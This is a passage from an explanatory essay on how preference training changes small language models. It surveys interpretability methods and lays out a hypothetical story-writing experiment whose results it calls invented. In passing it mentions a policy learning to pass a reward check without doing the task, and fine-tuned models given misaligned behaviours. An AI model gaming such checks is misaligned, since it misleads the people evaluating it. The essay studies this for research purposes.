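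A probe that predicts reward from a policy's activations doesn't show that the policy is trying to obtain reward. A model needs to represent sentiment to predict film reviews, so a probe for a sentiment reward might work equally well before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise caution about what researchers conclude from the presence of information in a network.

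The experimenter can test whether preference training affected the signal by training the same kind of probe on the reference model and comparing the results. To test whether the policy uses the signal, the experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the responses change. Even a large effect would not show that the policy represents the reward or predicts how a story will end, because the policy might simply use a cheerfulness feature to choose cheerful words.

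A policy that pursues a goal would choose words for what they lead to. If the labeller rewards only happy endings, the experimenter could test for this by writing openings where a cheerful next word makes a happy ending less likely. When a child is about to walk onto thin ice, for example, the story is more likely to end well if the next word is "carefully" than if it is "happily". A policy with a habit of cheerful language would tend to choose "happily", while one that selects words for their likely outcome would choose "carefully", including in situations unlike those in training.

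Choosing "carefully" would not settle the question either, because the policy could have learned that careful children appear in happy stories. The experimenter would also need to find an internal estimate of the ending, change it, and check that the earlier word choice changes to match. A one-layer policy that writes a single word has no later words to plan, so a decodable reward signal in such a model is almost certainly something simpler than planning.

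### Comparing features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder can find changes that the experimenter didn't think to probe for. It is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the activations of the reference model and the policy. For each token, it computes one set of active features, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, one for each model.

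The lengths of these vectors indicate how much the feature matters in each model. The relative decoder norm is the length of the reference model's vector divided by the sum of both lengths. If the lengths are 0.1 for the reference model and 0.9 for the policy, the value is 0.1, which suggests a feature found mostly in the policy. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature.

This measure can be misleading. The usual sparsity penalty on feature activations pushes weak features towards zero. If a feature is faint in the reference model, the penalty can shrink its decoder vector for that model to almost nothing, so the feature appears to be new. The crosscoder can also represent one idea with different combinations of features in the two models, so neither combination looks shared.

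In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) avoided this penalty and kept only the strongest activations in each batch. They also addressed another weakness of crosscoders, which learn mainly to reconstruct common patterns and so can miss a rare feature that explains little of the activations but causes the behaviour of interest.

The method reserves 20% of the features for what the models share. The other 80% must also predict the difference between the two models' activations, which stops the shared features from absorbing it. The training text includes responses written by each model, and both models read the same responses, which makes the difference easier to detect. The training set had about 200 million tokens.

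Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with a known behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The three most distinctive features were examined for each model. A method succeeded if adding or subtracting a feature's vector changed the behaviour and the texts that activated the feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary crosscoders on four or five.

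To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked specific to either copy. A method could pass this test and still misname features when the models differ.

None of the ten models is described as trained on preferences, so the results don't establish that the method works after DPO, PPO or GRPO. Preference training may affect more features than teaching a model one false fact does. For a one- or two-layer policy, comparing the attention heads directly is probably easier and more exact. A crosscoder makes more sense when the policy has several MLP layers and the output comparison has found changes that no single component explains.

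### Does training redirect what was already there?

Some researchers think fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms and rarely builds new ones. Kassem and colleagues cite several earlier studies for this view, including work by Jain and colleagues on fine-tuning with synthetic tasks. The toxicity experiment is more directly relevant because it used DPO, whereas Jain and colleagues' work didn't involve preference training.

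Lee, Bai and colleagues began by locating toxicity in the original GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. Each MLP neuron has a key vector, which determines when the neuron activates, and a value vector, which the neuron then adds to the residual stream. The researchers ranked the neurons by how closely the direction of their value vectors matched the probe's, and selected the top 128. Many of the selected value vectors raised the probability of insults and obscene words.

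Subtracting these directions from the last layer's activations made the model less toxic, so the directions influence its output. The score for DPO is shown for comparison.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Subtract one neuron's value vector | 0.305 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 |

After DPO, the toxic neurons' key and value vectors were almost identical to the originals, but the neurons activated less. Small changes throughout the network had moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. Lee, Bai and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons and report that reactivating them made the model toxic again.

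Small changes in many layers can add up to a large effect on one neuron, even when the neuron's own weights haven't changed. Suppose a neuron activates strongly when the dot product of the residual stream and its key vector is above zero, and on a certain prompt that product is 0.30 before training. If training changes 12 earlier layers so that each lowers the product by 0.04, it becomes −0.18 and the neuron barely activates.

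The experiment shows clearly that the toxic vectors remain in the trained model. It is less clear how much of the fall in toxicity comes from bypassing them by activating their neurons less. Copying the trained model's activations for those neurons into the original model and calculating a patching score for toxicity would help answer this.

The training data may also have favoured the result. The preferred responses came from ordinary GPT-2, while the rejected ones came from a version the researchers had steered towards toxicity with the same probe. DPO therefore trained the policy to avoid text produced by steering along the direction they later examined. A labeller choosing between two ordinary responses would give a less targeted signal, and the policy might change differently.

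Delta-Crosscoder provides newer evidence, though not from preference training. In most cases, adding a feature's vector to the original model's activations produced the fine-tuned behaviour. For example, the original model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when the researchers added the vector. Kassem and colleagues conclude that some of the misaligned behaviour they studied was already latent in the original model.

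Steering tests only part of that conclusion. It shows that the original model's later layers can turn the added vector into the behaviour, but not that its earlier layers would ever compute the vector. Fine-tuning might have built a new component to do that. One exception was a model that had learned to prefer cats. Adding its vector to the original model made the original talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so the specific preference for cats apparently needed something else that fine-tuning had changed.

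The evidence from PPO and GRPO is less direct. Tigges's PPO analysis found where two models differed but didn't test whether the components had similar functions before training. The GRPO studies of Zhu and colleagues, and of Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, show that the pretrained model strongly influences which weights change, but a network could still use those weights to compute something new.

A short preference-training run probably redirects existing mechanisms more than it creates new ones, at least when the policy learns from its own responses. Such training can reinforce only what the policy already writes, and small updates can more easily change when a component activates than create a complicated circuit. The claim is less certain for DPO on another model's responses, which changed over 90% of the weights in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison. It is also less certain for a very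 small policy. If a one-layer model has no head that connects "lost" with "sad", training may have to create that connection.

An experimenter can test the claim one component at a time by giving the reference model's version of a component the input that the policy's version receives. If the two outputs match, training changed the input but not the component. If they differ, training changed how the component responds, and comparing the two versions on many prompts can show whether the component has a new function or performs its old one more strongly.

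When only the input has changed, the experimenter still has to explain the shift. If adding the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt reproduces the behaviour, training has probably made certain words more likely regardless of context. If the shift occurs only in some contexts, such as after a child loses a toy, some component must detect those contexts. Applying the same input test to that component would show whether the reference model could already detect them.

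## Designing an experiment that can be interpreted

How interpretable a trained policy is depends mostly on choices the experimenter makes before training. The experiment below and its results are invented, but the datasets and models are real.

### The task and the policy

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how preference training changes a small model that writes children's stories. In every opening, a character loses something, and an ending is happy if the character gets it back. This definition is narrow, but a few lines of code can check it by looking for the object's name near a phrase such as "found it" or "gave it back". This check is the gold reward. The experimenter marks 300 endings by hand to see how often the check is wrong, and later reads samples from every trained policy in case one has learned to pass the check without writing a happy ending.

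The policy first trains on *TinyStories*. Some of its stories were generated from prompts that asked for a bad ending, so a model trained on them should write both good and bad endings. The data needs cleaning, however. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the stories in *TinyStories* contain the words "once upon a time". In a one-layer model trained on the dataset, stray characters accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the unusually strong token associations in the weights. Someone studying that model could easily mistake a flaw in the data for a result of training. The paper's replacement dataset, SimpleStories, is more varied, but *TinyStories* is useful here because it has a version with instructions that can ask for a bad ending.

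The experimenter copies the policy's architecture from the smallest SimpleStories model, which has four layers, vectors of length 128, 1.25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. With vectors of this length, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would need 6.4 million parameters for the embedding alone, about five times as many as the whole SimpleStories model has.

The policy also needs enough pretraining. In *Once Upon a Time*, a model pretrained on 20 million words learned to write longer stories during reinforcement learning, but the teacher's scores stayed near zero. Models pretrained on 90 or 200 million words improved the most. The stories grew longer partly because the reward included a length bonus. Before the KL penalty, a story of the maximum 100 tokens earned 0.29 even if the teacher gave it no points, about the same as a 20-token story with 3 of the teacher's 9 points.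 The invented experiment has no length bonus, and the experimenter labels only pairs whose endings are about equally long.

### Prompts that differ in one respect

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda recommends starting with two inputs that are nearly the same but lead the model to do importantly different things. Whatever the two runs have in common then cancels out, which leaves less of the network to explain. The experimenter could compare these prompts:

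- "Tom looked under the bed. The ball was there. Tom felt"
- "Tom looked under the bed. The ball was gone. Tom felt"

The two prompts differ by only one word, so the experimenter can copy activations between them position by position, provided "there" and "gone" are each a single token. Before training, the model should favour "happy" after the first prompt and "sad" after the second.

Another set of prompt pairs uses the instructions in the *TinyStories* data. One prompt asks for dialogue and a bad ending, and the other asks for dialogue and a plot twist. Comparing them before and after training shows whether the policy still follows a request for a bad ending. The experimenter writes 50 pairs of each kind and sets half aside to test the finished explanation.

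### The labeller, the training and the stopping rule

The labeller is Qwen3-8B, which compares two endings to the same opening in both orders. The experimenter averages the probabilities from the two orders and keeps the result as a soft label. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a reward model for stories, also collects judgements in both orders. The labeller has to pass the audit described earlier before it labels the full set. *Once Upon a Time* chose Llama 3.1 8B as its teacher partly because that model's scores best matched the developers' impressions, and acknowledges that human annotations would strengthen the approach.

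The pretrained model already writes stories in the right form, so it can serve as the reference model without an SFT stage. A reward model of the same size learns from the soft labels, and Dr. GRPO then trains the policy with a KL penalty.

The experimenter analyses the first checkpoint whose KL divergence from the reference model reaches 2. Using the same threshold for every policy keeps the comparison fair, since a policy that has moved further will usually show larger internal changes. A KL of 2 is also enough for the task, because raising the share of happy endings from 40% to 95% requires a divergence of only about 0.7 if nothing else changes. Choosing the checkpoint with the best gold reward would be a mistake, because the experimenter would then be using the same measure to select the policy and to evaluate it.

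### Writing down the prediction

Before training, the experimenter records what they expect to change inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, says that interpretability researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions. It recommends testing whether an explanation makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. A prediction written after the results are known is much weaker evidence, because the experimenter can adjust it to fit them.

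Here the policy could learn to use cheerful words whatever happens, in which case "happy" would become more likely relative to "sad" after "gone" as well as after "there". Or it could learn to change the plot, in which case it would write "there" more often after "The ball was", but Tom would still be sad when the ball was gone.

The experimenter predicts that training will make cheerful words more likely. These words are already common in the reference model's endings, so training would reinforce them often if the labeller wrongly rewards them. Raising a word's probability regardless of context also takes little computation, so a change near the output could be enough. The experimenter therefore predicts, in writing, that restoring the reference model's last MLP will remove at least half of the gain in "happy" after "gone".

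### The controls

Each control changes one part of the experiment.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | The rule relabels the same 10,000 pairs | Correct labels would have had the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | Half the labels, chosen at random, switch to the other ending | Any training of this kind would have had the same effect |
| Second labeller family | Llama-3.1-8B labels the pairs | The effect is peculiar to Qwen |
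| SFT on the best samples | Next-token prediction replaces reinforcement learning | The effect requires reinforcement learning |
| Several seeds | Only the random seed | The effect is an accident of one run |
| Copying network | A second network learns to imitate the finished policy | The behaviour needs every component that changed |

The gold control uses the rule to make labels instead of using it directly as the reward. Using it as the reward would remove the reward model as well as the language model labeller, so the experimenter couldn't tell which change mattered.

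A reward model trained on shuffled labels will give nearly every ending the same score, so training on those scores would barely change the policy. The experimenter should rescale the rewards to have the same spread as in the main run. The policy will then follow an arbitrary preference that the reward model picked up from noise. Different shuffles should produce different arbitrary preferences, so only changes that recur across them are general effects of training.

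For the SFT control, the reference model writes 20 endings to each opening, and the experimenter trains it on the one that the reward model scores highest. Selecting the best of n samples gives a KL divergence of about

ln n − (n − 1) / n,

which is 2.05 for n = 20, close to the stopping point of the main run. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The optimal policy at a KL of 2 averages 2.0 above it. The two methods therefore apply similar selection pressure, although the experimenter still has to measure the KL of the model after SFT.

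The copying network comes from another problem on Nanda's list, about agents that play games or solve simple tasks. He suggested training a second network to reproduce a trained agent's output logits. He guessed that reinforcement learning leaves behind "vestigial organs", components that were useful early in training but no longer matter, and that the copy would lack them. In the story experiment, the copy starts from the reference model and learns to match the policy's next-token probabilities.

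### Comparing the results

Suppose the experimenter trains five seeds of each policy and gets these averages. The last column gives the increase, relative to the reference model, in the logit of "happy" minus the logit of "sad" after the prompt "The ball was gone. Tom felt".

| Training | Object comes back | Cheerful last sentence | Increase for "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 0 |
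| Qwen labels | 62% | 93% | 2.0 |
| Gold labels | 85% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Shuffled labels | 41% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Llama labels | 70% | 75% | 0.9 |
| SFT on best samples, Qwen labels | 60% | 90% | 1.9 |

The Qwen-labelled and gold-labelled policies differ only in their labels, so the labels account for 1.7 of the 2.0. Llama's labels also raise "happy", though by less than half as much. Both labellers therefore seem to reward cheerful words for their own sake, and Qwen does so more strongly. If the experimenter had used only Qwen, they could have mistaken a quirk of one labeller for a general result about AI feedback.

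Shuffled labels produce an increase of 0.1, so training on the model's own samples has almost no effect here without a real preference. SFT on the best samples produces an increase of 1.9, compared with 2.0 from reinforcement learning. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3, the standard error of a difference between two five-run averages is 0.19, so the gap could easily be chance. It would therefore be wrong to describe the cheerful-word habit as an effect of reinforcement learning, because SFT on endings selected with the same reward model produces it about as well. An increase of only 0.5 after SFT would have supported attributing the habit to reinforcement learning.

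The same comparisons can help explain changes in a policy's components. If an attention head in layer 2 changes in every policy trained on Qwen's labels, including those trained by SFT, but in none trained on gold labels, the change probably comes from Qwen's labels. If the head changes after reinforcement learning with every set of labels, even shuffled ones, but not after SFT, the algorithm is the more likely cause.

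If the copying network behaves like the policy but this head has not changed in it, the behaviour doesn't require the change, though the policy may still use it. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a mechanism in the copy may be absent from the original, or vice versa. To test whether the policy uses the change, the experimenter can restore the head's original weights in the policy at several checkpoints. If restoring them changes the behaviour at step 50 but not at the end of training, the head fits Nanda's idea of a leftover.

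### The label budget

The average *TinyStories* story has 175 words according to Finke and colleagues, or roughly 230 tokens. If the opening takes 130 tokens and each ending takes 100, a comparison contains 330 tokens of story. Allowing 270 for the instructions gives 600. Labelling 10,000 pairs in both orders therefore takes

10,000 × 2 × 600 = 12 million input tokens.

The labeller writes nothing, so there are no output tokens to pay for.

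An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ for the whole job. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour would finish in about half an hour, for about $1. A commercial model would cost $12 at $1 per million input tokens and $60 at $5. At GPT-4's 2023 price of $30 per million, the same labels would have cost $360. Adding the second labeller doubles these figures, but every seed can use the same labels.

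Scoring stories during training would take far more calls. In *Once Upon a Time*, each run took 20 GPU hours, and the teacher scored 331,200 stories. Even at 300 tokens per call, scoring them would take 99 million tokens for one policy, about eight times the budget above.

Human labelling is possible at this scale but costs much more than using a language model. *End-to-end Story Plot Generator* (2023) used human answers to questions about 7,000 pairs of story plots, including which one had the better ending. In 2023, Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for simple classification by people. Each invented comparison has about 250 words of story text, so one label would cost $0.55 and 10,000 would cost $5,500. At one minute per pair, labelling 10,000 pairs would take 167 hours. Labelling 300 takes five hours, so the experiment uses people only to check the language model's labels.

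### Nanda's advice on method

Nanda's advice to use the smallest model that works makes sense here because every extra layer adds components that could explain a behaviour. In this experiment, "works" can mean passing the best-of-eight test described earlier. If the four-layer model passes, the experimenter should try two layers before training any policies.

He also advises setting the random seed so that the code gives the same result each time. If "happy" suddenly becomes common between steps 100 and 120, the experimenter can then rerun that part of training and save every step. The experiment still needs the runs with other seeds.

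Saving many checkpoints matters more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training because the training data changes as the policy changes. A later analysis may need the policy that generated a particular batch. A checkpoint of this model takes 5 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 500 fit in 2.5 gigabytes.

Nanda advises understanding the final model before studying earlier checkpoints, at least the parts of its behaviour that matter to the project. The experimenter then knows what to measure at earlier steps. Nanda is also more comfortable with a crude automated measure if it agrees with more rigorous methods on the final model. For example, if careful patching shows that one MLP produces most of the cheerful-word habit, the experimenter can track that MLP's direct effect on "happy" through all 500 checkpoints. A good first step in studying the earlier checkpoints is to repeat the full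 analysis on one intermediate checkpoint and see what no longer holds.

Nanda expects many "rabbit holes and weird anomalies" in this kind of work, so he limits how long he spends on each before reconsidering his priorities. An anomaly that doesn't affect the written prediction can usually wait.

### Do small models share mechanisms with large ones?

Few people are interested in a 1.25-million-parameter model for its own sake, so the experiment needs to teach us something about larger models. Some findings may carry over, since induction heads appear in both small and large models. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that models converge. In the weak version, different models learn similar algorithms but may represent them differently. In the strong version, the representations converge too. They find reasonable support for the weak version, but evidence for the strong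 version has proved fragile. If only the weak version holds, even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to another.

Sharkey and colleagues also worry that if the field concentrates on small toy models, it may reward methods that don't work in the settings that matter for safety. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found neurons for syntax, the states of characters and simple story conventions in five-layer models also trained on *TinyStories*. It says that models of this size can't represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. A large model might use those abilities to pursue a preference, and a small story model would give no evidence of how.

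The best reply is to test the finding at several model sizes. The SimpleStories models range from 1.25 to 35 million parameters and from 4 to 12 layers, with the same data and vocabulary, and Finke and colleagues released their training code. The models differ even within this range. When Finke and colleagues trained probes to detect a story's topic, theme, style and narrative features, the smallest model often reached only half of the best accuracy. If the cheerful-word habit has the same cause at every size, that cause becomes a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger model, though this is still far from evidence about a frontier assistant.

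Small story models have other advantages. Sharkey and colleagues want the field to agree on a few standard models to study, as biologists did with fruit flies. The models should be open, cheap and representative, with public training data and versions trained from different seeds. A small story model can meet all the other requirements, but whether it is representative is in dispute.

### Can AI labels stand in for human ones?

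An experiment with an AI labeller is weakest as evidence about human preferences. Earlier sections described labellers that favour longer answers, certain positions and particular styles, and no analysis of the policy can correct for these biases. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that understanding a mechanism doesn't show whether its behaviour reflects what people intended. For example, the experimenter could fully explain the cheerful-word circuit and still learn only what Qwen rewards.

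This may not matter much for Nanda's question about how preference training changes a network, because a consistent preference can help answer that question wherever it comes from.

Human labels are less consistent than AI labels. Several people will disagree with one another, and each may be inconsistent from day to day, while one model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. A policy trained on the model's labels may therefore develop a simpler or stronger preference than one trained on human labels. An experiment that uses only AI labels can support claims about learning from a consistent labeller, but claims about RLHF would require training at least one policy on human labels, which would cost several thousand dollars.

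### Is the result tractable?

Preference training could fail to help, as it did with the smaller model in *BabyStories*. The best-of-eight test should detect a hopeless setup within a day.

A successful run might still be hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe how explanations changed for small networks trained on group operations, a well-defined mathematical task. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, and another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Story writing has no exact definition, so there is even less reason to expect a first explanation to be final.

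This is a good argument against aiming for a complete explanation of the policy. It is weaker against a limited claim, such as "restoring the last MLP removes 60% of the increase in 'happy' on the 25 prompt pairs held back". Barez and colleagues recommend stating claims this way, with the share of the behaviour or network that the analysis covered. The group-operation work also made progress, since the last account kept what was right in the earlier ones. In the story experiment, the controlled comparisons can show whether the last MLP's change came from the labeller, the algorithm or fine-tuning in general, even if nobody can work out what that MLP computes.
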